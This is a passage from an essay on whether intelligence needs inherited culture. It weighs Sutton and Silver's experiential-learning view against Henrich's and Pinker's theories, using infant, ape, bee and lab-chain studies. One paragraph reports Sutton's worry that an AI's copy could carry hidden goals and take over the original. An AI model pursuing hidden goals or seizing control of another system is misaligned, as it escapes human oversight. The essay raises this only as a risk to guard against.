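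So Silver is right that the model would sometimes need to run a test, however much it had read. But the example counts equally against learning without any inheritance, because such a learner could measure shadows all its life without the geometry needed to interpret them. In Silver and Sutton's own history of physics, too, each generation tested ideas it had received from the one before. They add that experience in the physical world takes time, since even a drug designed by AI has to go through trials, and that this might slow AI that improves itself. It would also slow a learner that started from nothing, which would have to repeat the history of medicine and wait to see how each patient responded.

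### Two attempts to build it

Silver left DeepMind and launched Ineffable Intelligence in London in early 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he has argued that reinforcement learning is the only way to AI that surpasses human knowledge. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes his aim of building a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of his investors, Huang and Lin, describe a "superlearner" that would start with basic motor skills and might rediscover language, science and mathematics without pretraining or imitation.

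If this worked, it would be very close to a counterexample to step 1 of the dependence argument. But Huang and Lin also say that the agent will learn in "a world built to teach it". People will build that world, and they will have to decide what the agent encounters there and in what order. A well-designed series of problems can pass on a great deal of what its designers know without giving the agent any examples to copy. Javed's complaint about simulators that depend on human engineers seems to apply here too.

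Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. In June, Stanciuc (2026) described the company as having "grand ambitions and no product" in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. When Kahn wrote about its new hires in September, the company confirmed them but declined to comment further.

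Sutton and Javed have started a company, Oak Lab (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, they want to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology, since just storing that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He thinks it could be feasible in five to ten years.

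They first want to remove the obstacle of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns from one new example at a time tends to lose what it already knew. Sutton proposes giving every weight its own step size, so that most weights hardly move and only the relevant ones change quickly. He and his colleagues have also published a method called continual backprop. An ordinary network starts with varied random weights but loses that variety as it learns. Continual backprop keeps adding a few units with random weights, and further training shows which of them are useful.

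That algorithm is a real result, but it predates the company and is only one component. Sutton says combining the pieces is work for the next couple of years. He also says the field has yet to produce a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it. Javed limits that claim to systems that discover their own abstractions. Neither company appears to have shown the kind of agent it describes.

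### The seal hunter

In their 2025 interview, Patel put Henrich's theory to Sutton using the example of Arctic seal hunting. A hunter has to find the seal, kill it and prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. Patel said nobody could reason all of this out, so young hunters have to imitate their elders.

Sutton said he thought about it the same way, but called such learning "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning, prediction learning". He conceded that it perhaps distinguishes people from many animals, but he finds that distinction less interesting than what people and animals share. Earlier in the conversation, Patel had pointed out that no animal can make semiconductors or go to the moon, and said he wanted to understand what enables people to do these things. Sutton answered that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be almost all the way to understanding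 human intelligence.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "small". Imitation may be a small addition to the mechanisms of learning and still have an enormous effect on what a population can do, and Henrich's theory requires only the enormous effect. Squirrels already have prediction and trial and error, but they have almost no technology. So if imitation is what sets people apart, Sutton has conceded most of what step 1 claims about humans. By 2026 he was telling Sequoia Capital that learning from others is "extremely important" and that culture gives people big advantages.

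His use of "experience" narrows the gap further. Silver and Sutton note that a dog learns entirely from experience, although its experience includes people. Javed likewise expects machines to encounter human culture and learn from it. An agent that watched its elders hunt seals would be learning both socially and from experience in this sense. Only a learner like the one Ineffable's investors describe would learn without culture.

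### Is imitation a basic process?

Sutton went further in the interview, saying that psychology recognises no basic animal learning process called imitation. When Patel suggested that children learn by imitating, Sutton asked about the first six months, when he sees babies waving their hands and moving their eyes without copying anyone.

Developmental psychologists have argued about this for decades. In *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates* (1977), Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore studied babies between 12 and 21 days old. An adult stuck out his tongue, opened his mouth, pushed out his lips or moved his fingers. Observers who didn't know which gesture the baby had seen then judged what the baby did next. Babies tended to make the matching gesture. This was surprising because a baby can't see its own face. It would have to connect the sight of someone else's tongue with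 the feeling of its own, and it had had very little chance to learn that connection.

Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) ran a much larger test in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*. They showed 106 babies eleven different gestures and events at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. They needed a wide range because babies often stick out their tongues at anything interesting, which looks like imitation if researchers only test how they respond to an adult doing the same. They found that the babies were as likely to produce a gesture after seeing something else as after seeing the gesture itself.

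Meltzoff and colleagues criticised the procedure and found signs of tongue imitation when they reanalysed the data. A later meta-analysis, by a group that included Oostenbroek, found an average positive effect across published studies, but the size of the effect depended partly on which research group ran the study. Newborn imitation is therefore weak evidence against Sutton. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that babies learn to imitate through ordinary associative learning, for instance when adults copy their expressions. If she is right, imitation is important but not basic, which is roughly what Sutton believes.

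Older children are a much harder case for him. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching* (2005), Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first pushed a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing useful, and then used it to reach the reward through an opening in the front. When the box was opaque, both chimpanzees and children tended to copy the whole routine. When it was transparent, they could see that a barrier kept the stick in the top away from the reward, and the chimpanzees mostly skipped that step while the children mostly kept it.

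Psychologists call this overimitation. Trial and error doesn't easily explain it, because the children had never been rewarded for poking that hole. Nor does a prediction about the box, because they could see that the poke achieved nothing. Many children kept copying even when Derek Lyons and colleagues (2007) told them to leave out any silly, unnecessary steps, which suggests they weren't just doing what they thought the adult wanted. Copying every step wastes effort on a transparent box, but it could save the life of someone learning to prepare cassava, who can't see which steps matter.

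Sutton can reply that his deeper objection is to supervised learning, in which a system receives the correct output for each input. A child who hears someone say "Paris" hears the sound but isn't told how to move the tongue and lips to make it. Javed adds that another person's muscle movements would produce a different sound in the child's mouth anyway. The child has to find the right movements by trial and error. A demonstration can therefore give the child a goal, which the child learns to reach through practice. A reinforcement learner could work this way too if its reward included matching other people.

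This is a good objection to the idea that children learn as language models do in pretraining, but it doesn't refute Henrich's argument. The seal hunter's elders didn't need to tell him how to contract his muscles, but they did show him where to wait, what to use and what to do with the meat, and he would not have found all that out by practising. A machine might get such knowledge another way. Sutton suggests copying what one learner knows directly into the next.

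## The case that culture makes up for human limits machines do not share

Advanced technology might need accumulated knowledge even if nobody had to learn it from anyone else. This middle position accepts Henrich's view that no one could work out how to build a satellite in a single lifetime, so the knowledge has to build up over time. But it treats imitation, teaching and writing as ways to get around the limits of small human brains and human mortality. A mind without those limits might accumulate the same knowledge by other means, for example if engineers could copy one machine's knowledge directly into the next.

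### The cultural brain

Some of the best support for this position comes from a model of animal evolution. The human brain more than tripled in size over the last few million years, even though brain tissue uses a lot of energy and large heads make birth difficult. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) proposes that brains grew because they store and manage useful knowledge, which an animal can discover alone or learn from others.

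They tested the idea with a computer simulation that began with 50 groups of ten individuals. Each individual had a brain size and an amount of knowledge, which couldn't exceed the brain's size but could be well below it. An individual with a brain of size *b* and no knowledge had a *b*²/10,000 chance of dying before it could breed, which is 1 per cent at size 10, 25 per cent at size 50 and 100 per cent at size 100. Knowledge reduced this risk, especially in rich environments, where a little knowledge gave access to a lot of food.

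Each life had four stages:

- At birth, an individual inherited its parent's brain size and learning habits, with occasional mutations. The habits included how often it learned from others and how well it picked out the ones who knew most.
- It then learned twice, first from its parent or by itself, and later from other adults or by itself. The second round stood for a longer youth.
- One individual in ten moved to another group.
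- Some died and the rest bred. Groups that knew more could support more members.

Suppose a lone learner can fill half its brain with knowledge. With a brain of size 20, it will know about 10 units, and so will its children and grandchildren, because each starts from nothing. Someone who copies 95 per cent of what a lone learner knows will usually know slightly less, 9.5 units. But results vary, and if one copyist reaches 11, the next generation can learn from that individual, and one of them may reach 12. Eventually there may be more to know than a brain of size 20 can hold. Natural selection then favours larger brains, despite their drawbacks, and a second round of learning to fill them. More knowledge also supports larger groups, which give the next generation more to copy.

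Muthukrishna and colleagues ran each simulation for 200,000 generations, about the time since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split. They counted culture as cumulative once an individual with an average brain had less than a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching the group's average knowledge alone. Most populations never met that threshold. To meet it, populations that started out as lone learners needed almost perfect copying, while those that already learned socially needed only about 85 per cent accuracy. Populations also needed a rich environment and ancestors who were fairly good at finding things out alone, since otherwise there was little worth copying. But if lone learning worked too well, copying had trouble spreading.

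The last condition was that the most knowledgeable individuals did not have far more offspring than the rest. When they did, brains grew quickly but the population became too uniform. It no longer had enough individuals inclined to learn from others, so it remained a population of large-brained lone learners and often died out.

The simulation shows that culture could have driven the growth of the human brain, but not that it did. Muthukrishna and colleagues also fixed the accuracy of copying in each run instead of letting it evolve, and their simulation has no lifespans in years. A later modelling paper, *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, cites research that links brain volume to social learning, longevity and group size in primates, whales and dolphins. These correlations are suggestive, but they don't establish which came first.

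### Whether machines have the same limits

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thinks this model explains why people need social learning and why, for the same reasons, AI might not. In the simulation, the penalty for having a brain rises with the square of its size. Suppose that discovering one fact takes one unit of learning, and that a brain that does *n* units of learning has a penalty of *n*². A single brain that discovered 100 facts would have a penalty of 10,000. A hundred brains that discovered one fact each would have a total penalty of only 100. If each brain then used a second unit of learning to pick up the other 99 facts from the others, its penalty would be 4, and the total would be 400. Shah assumes that the penalty for a machine rises only in proportion to its size. One machine could then discover all 100 facts for a penalty of 100, and dividing the work among several machines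 would not reduce the total. A machine also need not age or die, so there is less need for it to pass on what it knows.

The argument about the burden of size is the weaker part of this case. In the cultural brain model, a larger brain burdens an individual however that individual acquired its knowledge. If all hundred brains have to hold all 100 facts, learning them from neighbours doesn't avoid that burden. The computing an AI needs also may not rise only in proportion to its size. In an ordinary neural network, every weight takes part in processing every piece of training text, so doubling both the network and the text roughly quadruples the computing. Machines might therefore also save some computing by dividing up the work.

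The argument from death is stronger. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that animals learn a great deal during their lives and lose it all when they die, while natural selection only slightly changes the traits of the next generation. This exaggerates the loss, because many animals learn from their parents, but a great deal is certainly lost. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs* gives a rough estimate of how much a species gains by passing on even a little of what it learns. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. If one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives them, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The estimate assumes that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of natural selection, which is very hard to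 check.

Machines may not escape ageing completely. Without something like Sutton's continual backprop, a network that had been learning for decades might become bad at learning new things, and its owners might prefer to train a new one.

Shah expects AI to learn from people in practice, because this lets it use what they already know. But he thinks social learning would take it only to about the human level, and that beyond that point it would do better to concentrate on learning for itself.

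### Copying instead of teaching

Sutton made a similar argument when talking to Patel. He said that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, but a digital mind could do it once and its successors could start from a copy. He thought copying would avoid a huge amount of repeated learning and be much more important than learning from people.

The rate at which people convey information in speech shows how different this is from teaching. Christophe Coupé and colleagues studied 17 languages in 2019 and found that this rate is nearly the same in all of them. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* reports that a syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits, depending on the language. Five bits are enough to identify one of 32 equally likely syllables, and eight bits are enough to identify one of 256. Multiplying the bits per syllable by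 the number of syllables per second gives about 39 bits a second.

A person who listened to speech for 16 hours a day from birth to age 20 would receive about 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes, about a thousand times as much. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could transmit the whole model without error in less than half an hour. Sending the same amount of information by speech, at 16 hours a day, would take about 19,500 years.

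However, these figures measure storage and transmission rather than knowledge. The model takes up the same 2 terabytes before training, when its weights are random and it knows nothing. Half an hour of gossip may contain as many bits as half an hour of instruction on how to make cassava safe. A short statement can also be far more useful than its length suggests. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, and someone who knows enough mathematics can use it to predict the paths of planets, but the reader must already have most of the knowledge that makes it useful. The 2 gigabytes also leave out what children learn from what they see and do.

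Speech also has an advantage over copying. Anyone who knows the language can use a spoken instruction, even though no two brains have the same wiring. A file of weights works only in a network of the design it came from, so engineers who invent a better design usually can't just load the old weights into it. They can have the old model produce examples for the new one to learn from, but that is a form of teaching, and some knowledge may be lost.

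It is also unclear whether copying removes the need for culture or is just a very efficient kind of culture. If each machine started with its predecessor's knowledge and improved on it, the result after many versions would fit the definition of cumulative culture. Like Searle's creature that writes its experience into its DNA, such machines would count against step 3 of the dependence argument but not step 1.

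### Civilization as compensation

Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution*, takes the idea much further. He defines civilization as a set of technologies that help intelligent beings exist, think and explore the universe. In his view, people had to build it because of their own limits. Writing makes up for poor memory, scientific instruments for weak senses, computers for limited reasoning, and communication networks for the difficulty of sharing thoughts.

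Vinn then imagines an immortal mind with perfect memory, unlimited reasoning, unrestricted senses and direct contact with other minds. Such a mind would have no use for civilization. He suggests that minds close to this ideal may already exist elsewhere in the universe. Some might descend from civilizations that no longer needed their technology, and others might have arisen in some unknown way without technology. Astronomers who search for radio signals or giant structures in space would miss both.

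As an argument about what is possible, this is nearly true by definition, because Vinn gives his imaginary mind everything that technology would otherwise provide. Unrestricted senses alone would replace telescopes, microscopes and many experiments. He doesn't explain how matter could produce such a mind.

Real machines get around only some of the limits on his list. An AI can have an excellent memory and outlast any person, but it observes the world through instruments that somebody has to build, and it runs on chips and electricity that take an industrial economy to produce. If civilization disappeared, it would be worse off than a human forager. Still, Vinn makes the useful, more modest point that how much a mind needs from civilization depends on what it can't do for itself.

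### Human knowledge as a starting point

In his October 2025 essay *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel defends a role for human knowledge, though a smaller one than Henrich's theory suggests. He argues that imitation gives a machine a prior, a set of reasonable first guesses that it can then improve through experience.

A made-up case shows why first guesses matter. Suppose that writing a program takes 100 decisions, each with ten options, only one of which works. A system that chose at random would succeed once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, so in practice it would never receive a reward to learn from. A system that had learned from human code to choose correctly 95 per cent of the time would succeed about once in 170 attempts, and reinforcement learning could then improve it. It would still learn slowly because, as Patel notes, an attempt can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and the reward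 at the end may provide only about one bit of information.

Patel borrows OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels. Both are in limited supply but can still be worth using. Patel argues that nobody could have gone from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels and fusion power without a cheap, plentiful fuel in between. The comparison isn't exact, because burning coal uses it up, whereas any number of models can train on the same book. Developers may still run short of text that their models haven't already seen.

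His other example is AlphaGo, a Go program that started by learning from human games. AlphaZero learned without them and became the better player, but both were better than any human. Patel infers that human data needn't do harm, although with enough training it may stop helping much. He thinks someone will probably find a general method of learning that starts from nothing and outperforms every earlier system. An AI that started by learning from human text might be the one to find it.

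On this view, human culture is useful to machines, and the first advanced ones may need it in practice, but intelligence does not strictly require it. The practical claim depends on developers' current methods. Patel says developers couldn't have trained a model from scratch to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, and the example of the 100 decisions suggests why. But a method that gave useful feedback after each decision, instead of only at the end, would make the search far easier.

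### What exact copying can't do

In Henrich's equation for the growth of skill, exact copying would reduce both the usual loss (α) and the variation between learners (β) to zero, so skill would neither fall nor rise. A thousand copies of a model that has misunderstood something will all misunderstand it in the same way. A machine can create variety by trying things at random, and its developers can have copies learn different things. But the developers then have to combine the results, and two copies may have changed the same weights in incompatible ways.

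Sutton raised this problem himself when he asked whether an AI with extra computing power should use it to become more capable or to send a copy of itself to study something on the other side of the planet. If it sent the copy, it might not be able to absorb what the copy had learned. He also warned that the copy's knowledge could contain viruses or hidden goals and might take over the original. It would be safer for the copy to write a report that the original could check before believing it. The original would then be learning from what another mind tells it, which is a form of social learning.

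A second difficulty, which Silver and Sutton acknowledge, is that tests in the physical world take time. Suppose a discovery takes people ten years, one spent thinking and nine waiting for results. A machine that thought infinitely fast would still need nine years. More copies of the machine would help if they could run experiments side by side, but not if each experiment depended on the result of the last. Sutton told Patel that mathematics differs from the physical world because a machine can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by computation, but has to learn what happens in the world. Waiting would only slow a machine down, though, and one that lasted for centuries could wait for the results.

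A lone learner can also get stuck on a wrong conclusion it reached early. Suppose a machine has to choose between two treatments. Treatment A works 60 per cent of the time and treatment B 80 per cent, but the machine starts without this information. It tries each one once and from then on always uses the one with the better record. There is a 12 per cent chance that A works the first time and B fails. B's success rate is then zero and A's will always be above zero, so the machine never tries B again, even if it treats patients for a thousand years.

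Ten copies of the machine made after this unlucky start would all avoid B. If ten machines had instead started separately and compared their results, the chance that all of them had begun this way would be less than one in a billion. A single machine could also guard against this error by occasionally trying a treatment it had rated worse, but its designers would have to build that in, and some patients would get worse care because of it. Human populations get some of this testing without planning it, because each child starts life without its parents' conclusions, and a few go on to try things their parents had given up on.

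## How far people and animals get without inherited knowledge

Steven Pinker's theory of human success is the main rival to Boyd and Henrich's, and evidence from people and animals can help decide between them. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), Pinker points out that plants and animals protect themselves with shells, poisons and speed, which take many generations to evolve. A person who can reason about causes can get past these defences within a lifetime. For example, a hunter who works out where antelopes drink can dig a pit beside their path, and the antelopes can't evolve a response in time.

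Pinker argues that causal reasoning, language and cooperation evolved together because each made the others more useful. Someone who has worked out how to build a trap has knowledge worth sharing. Language lets her share it without losing it, and cooperation gives her a reason to, since her listeners may return the favour. He thinks the same abilities later made science possible, because people can apply ideas about space and force to abstract subjects, as when they speak of prices rising.

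Pinker agrees with Boyd and Henrich that people learn a great deal from one another, but he thinks inventors usually have a rough idea of why their inventions work. If Pinker is right, people should be better than apes at reasoning both about objects and about one another. Clever adults should also cope fairly well in an unfamiliar place, and people should come to understand a technology better as they improve it.

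### Toddlers and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year but had not started school. Ten tasks were about the physical world and included tracking hidden food, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that would work. The other six were social and included following someone's gaze and copying a solution. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better at both kinds of task.

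The children did better than the chimpanzees only on the social tasks, where the children got 74 per cent of trials right, the chimpanzees 36 per cent and the orangutans 33 per cent. On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right, and orangutans 59 per cent.

One task accounts for much of that gap. An experimenter showed each participant how to solve a simple problem whose solution wasn't obvious. The children then succeeded on 86 per cent of trials, the chimpanzees on 10 per cent and the orangutans on 7. This task had only three trials but made up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees would fall from 38 percentage points to about 20.

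Chimpanzees and children also differed on individual physical tasks in ways the overall scores don't show. Chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to get an out-of-reach reward, succeeding 74 per cent of the time compared with the children's 23 per cent. Children were better when they had to make a judgement before touching anything, for instance when using a noise to work out where a reward was. Herrmann and colleagues therefore acknowledge that humans may be especially good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, which would fit Pinker's theory.

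The study suggests that children start out with a large advantage over chimpanzees in learning from others but little advantage in dealing with objects, which is closer to what Boyd and Henrich would expect. It compared two-year-olds with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average, so it can't show what human adults are able to invent.

### Stranded explorers and isolated islanders

Franklin's crew, who starved where the Netsilik lived well, are one example of capable adults failing in a strange place, and three explorers in central Australia are another. In April 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King returned to Cooper Creek from the north of the continent and found that the party waiting for them had left that same day. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers learned to gather and grind nardoo and ate a lot of it,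 but kept getting weaker. Burke and Wills died about ten weeks after reaching the creek. King went to live with the Yandruwandha and was alive when a rescue party arrived in September.

In 1994 John Earl and Barry McCleary proposed an explanation. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers had probably copied only part of the Yandruwandha's method of preparing it. As with cassava, the mistake was very hard to notice. Wills wrote in his journal that nardoo satisfied his appetite.

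These cases suggest that intelligent people can't quickly replace local knowledge, at least when important causes are hidden. They are weaker evidence about what people could eventually work out, because the men were in poor health and had little time. Writers may also choose the cases that best support their theory. The Scottish sailor Alexander Selkirk spent more than four years alone on an island off Chile and was in good health when a ship rescued him in 1709, but he had a gun, a hatchet and a knife, and earlier sailors had left goats on the island. All of these men had inherited knowledge, though much of the explorers' knowledge was of little use where they were.

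Tasmania might provide a much longer test. The sea cut the island off roughly 10,000 years ago, and Henrich attributes the Tasmanians' simple tools to their small population. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains at older sites but very few from the last 3,500 years or so. If Tasmanians still had a use for bone tools and fishing, more than a hundred generations of intelligent people failed to reinvent them.

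But the Tasmanians may have given up fishing and bone tools because they no longer wanted them. Some archaeologists think they stopped fishing because seals and seabirds provided more energy, and that they had used the bone tools to make warm clothing they later needed less. After the sea separated Tasmania from the mainland, mainlanders may also have invented some of the tools that Tasmania lacked, in which case the Tasmanians would never have lost those tools. The Polar Inuit are a stronger case for cultural loss because they clearly still wanted their kayaks.

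### A language without an older generation

Herrmann and colleagues predict that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills. Nobody could ethically test this, but many deaf children in Nicaragua grew up without one major part of culture, a language they could use. Until the late 1970s, most lived with hearing relatives and communicated with them through improvised gestures. Then new schools in Managua brought many of them together. The teachers had little success teaching them spoken Spanish, but the pupils developed a sign language among themselves, which younger children learned from them and changed.

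Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Asli Özyürek studied those changes in 2004 by comparing how ten signers from each of three successive cohorts described a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a steep street. Signers from the first cohort mostly showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement, as hearing Nicaraguans do when they gesture. Later cohorts mostly used one sign for rolling and another for going down. Separate signs are more useful because people can combine them in new ways, for example to describe something rolling up.

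Both theories can explain part of this. The children had no adult model for their grammar, which suggests that humans have strong language-learning abilities of their own, as Pinker has long argued. But building the language took a community and several cohorts. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied four deaf Nicaraguan adults who had never joined such a community or learned any conventional language. These adults had jobs and used money, yet they couldn't reliably show the exact number of objects in a set larger than three. Four people are too few to measure precisely what language contributes, but the study suggests that even exact counting depends on something most people inherit.

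Language is also easier to create than technology in one respect, because a new sign works if other people adopt it, whereas a kayak also has to float. Children's success in creating a language therefore doesn't show that they could create kayaks in the same way.

### Chains of learners in the laboratory

Psychologists can imitate generations by having people do a task one after another. *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture* (Caldwell, 2018) describes two such experiments, in which participants built paper planes or towers of raw spaghetti and modelling clay. Each person had five minutes to watch their predecessors and five minutes to build. Later participants made planes that flew farther and towers that stood taller, even though they had no more time than anyone else, so what they learned from their predecessors had become more valuable. But the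 tasks had to be simple enough to do in minutes, and one person with a whole afternoon could probably make an excellent paper plane without seeing anyone else's.

In a 2019 experiment, Derex and three colleagues tested whether people need to understand a device better to improve it. French students tried to make a wheel roll as quickly as possible down a one-metre track by moving four weights along its spokes. Two things affected its speed. The wheel was easier to set spinning when the weights were close to the axle, and it got a better initial push when its centre of mass started in the right position.

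The researchers arranged 70 students into 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. The average speed on the last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first students in the chains to 146 for the fifth. Those speeds correspond to times of 29 and 25 seconds. The best possible time was about 23 seconds.

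After finishing, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would go faster. The students' understanding had not improved along with the wheels. Scores averaged 4.6 out of 10 for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth, only a little better than chance.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who received a theory, 17 got one about the centre of mass, 15 got one about the distance of the weights from the axle, and only six got one covering both. The rest got irrelevant theories. Students whose theory covered one factor understood that factor better but the other worse, probably because they tried a narrower range of arrangements.

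This supports Boyd and Henrich's view that technology can improve without better understanding, but it doesn't show that understanding is unnecessary. The anthropologist Olivier Morin notes in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that the students avoided arrangements that would clearly have slowed the wheel, and he says people "do not tinker at random". The experiment also never had one student make all 25 attempts, so it can't show that a chain of five does better than one person.

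A later study, *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), gives Pinker's side more support. François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment and found that people's understanding did improve along with the wheel. Together, the two results suggest that people can improve a simple device without understanding it better, but sometimes learn how it works along the way. Neither study tested a device as complicated as a bow or a kayak.

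Other experiments have tested whether having more people to learn from helps a group develop and keep its skills. In a 2014 experiment by Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues, people learned an unfamiliar image-editing program and tried to reproduce a picture. Each learner received written instructions and results from either one person or five people in the previous generation. Those who learned from five people improved steadily over ten generations, as Caldwell also describes, while those who learned from one did not.

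The researchers then ran a similar test of whether people could keep a skill, starting with trained experts at tying knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster when each learner had only one teacher, as Henrich's model predicts. But the experiment varied the number of teachers per person, not the size of the population, so it supports his explanation of Tasmania less directly than it supports the idea that contact between people matters. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of this kind of research, reports that accumulation is also more likely in larger or partially connected groups.

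### Animals that learn what they did not invent

Two studies published in March 2024 challenged the view, held by many researchers, that only humans can learn from others a skill they could not discover alone. For *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a puzzle box containing sugar solution. To reach it, a bee had to push aside a blue tab, which earned no reward, and then push a red tab.

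Three colonies had access to the boxes without a trained bee, two for 36 hours over 12 days and one for 72 hours over 24 days. No bee opened a box. The researchers could train bees to open one only by temporarily adding a reward under the blue tab, and training took about two days. They then put untrained bees with trained ones in 15 pairs. Five of the untrained bees learned to open the box, but only two did so ten times or more.

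All five bees that learned had watched a trained bee squeeze past the tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose partners used two separate pushes learned. Ten pairs had squeezing partners, and all five successes would have fallen among them about one time in twelve even if the technique made no difference, so the pattern is suggestive but not conclusive. Bridges and colleagues think the squeeze may have helped by bringing the unrewarded push closer to the reward.

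In *Social learning and culture in bees*, Nityananda (2024) offers a simpler interpretation. Bees are attracted to other bees, and an untrained bee that stayed close to its partner presumably got some of the sugar. It could then have learned to associate the sequence of movements with the reward, much as it learns to associate a flower's colour with nectar. Nityananda also points out that the bees neither invented nor improved the technique. The experiment shows that an animal can acquire a skill it is unlikely to discover alone, but not that bees have cumulative culture. Wild bumblebees would have trouble developing cumulative culture because most colonies last less than a year and the surviving young queens have had little chance to learn from experienced bees.

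In the other study, *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave a box that took three steps to open to 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. None of them opened it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned over the next three months. The team used a statistical method that tests whether a skill spreads between animals that spend time together, and concluded that the chimpanzees had learned it socially.

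This is evidence against the "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis that ape cultures consist of behaviours individuals can come up with by themselves (outlined in the University of St Andrews' *Do as I do*, 2024). But three months of failure doesn't prove that a chimpanzee would never have found the solution. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* reviews an earlier experiment in which some captive chimpanzees eventually worked out a tool technique that nobody had shown them.

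In both 2024 studies, people invented the skill and trained the first animal, so the studies don't explain why chimpanzees, which can apparently learn difficult skills from each other, don't build up such skills themselves. One possible reason is that they rarely help each other learn. In 2012 the biologist Kevin Laland and his colleagues gave groups of children aged three and four, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a box with three levels, each building on the one before. Scientific American's *Sharing the Wealth (of Knowledge)* reports that all three species did well at the first level, but most of the chimpanzees and monkeys got no further. The children who did get further talked to, copied and taught one another, and shared the stickers they won.

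These habits went together with success, but the study can't show that they caused it. The psychologist Robert Kurzban suggested repeating the test with children who weren't allowed to speak. The primatologist Frans de Waal added that the children were playing for stickers and the other animals for food, which might have made the animals more competitive. The result also doesn't clearly favour either Boyd and Henrich's theory, which centres on teaching and copying, or Pinker's, which centres on language and cooperation.

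### Cumulative or open-ended?

Some animals seem to improve their traditions over generations. Bridges and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of homing pigeons repeatedly flew the same journey. When the researchers kept replacing the more experienced bird in each pair with a new one, the route became efficient more quickly than it did for fixed pairs or birds flying alone. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* describes bighorn sheep that people had moved to new areas. The sheep didn't migrate at first, but over several decades their descendants migrated farther and got better at finding fresh grass.

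Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude from such evidence that neither accumulation nor faithful transmission is unique to humans. They also compare human culture with other ways parents can influence their offspring, such as inherited chemical changes that affect how genes work. They consider seven other explanations for the unusual power of human culture and propose that this power comes from its open-endedness, which Derex defines as the capacity to keep producing new and increasingly varied results.

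Pigeons can shorten their route only until it is straight, but one human tool can help make others and open up new uses. A person who wants a kayak may need a needle to sew the skins, a drill to make the needle and a sharp stone for the drill, and each of these tools has other uses. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* makes a related distinction between improving the use of one physical effect, as most animals do, and combining several. For example, a bow combines the springiness of bent wood with the sharpness of an arrowhead.

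Researchers disagree about whether the animal cases are cumulative. Derex notes that they usually lack the sustained growth in complexity found in human culture, and a single pigeon might eventually find the best route by itself. Open-endedness is also hard to test, because researchers can observe only a limited number of inventions and have to judge whether more would follow.

If Morgan and Feldman are right, their proposal helps both sides. Boyd and Henrich can still say that people need culture to build advanced technology, but they can't explain human success by accumulation alone. Derex suggests that open-ended culture may require individuals who can set new goals, combine ideas and see analogies, abilities close to those Pinker thinks made science possible. The evidence from explorers and the wheel mostly supports Boyd and Henrich on how people acquire techniques they couldn't easily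 have worked out alone. Pinker better explains why bees and pigeons, which also learn from one another, have never built anything like a kayak.

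## Whether advanced technology requires a long childhood

A society that depends on kayaks or safely prepared cassava has to give its members time to learn to make them. Step 3 of the dependence argument generalizes this into the rule that a growing stock of knowledge needs a long period of dependent learning. The main evidence for this rule comes from anthropologists who measured how much food people produce and eat at different ages.

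### Embodied capital

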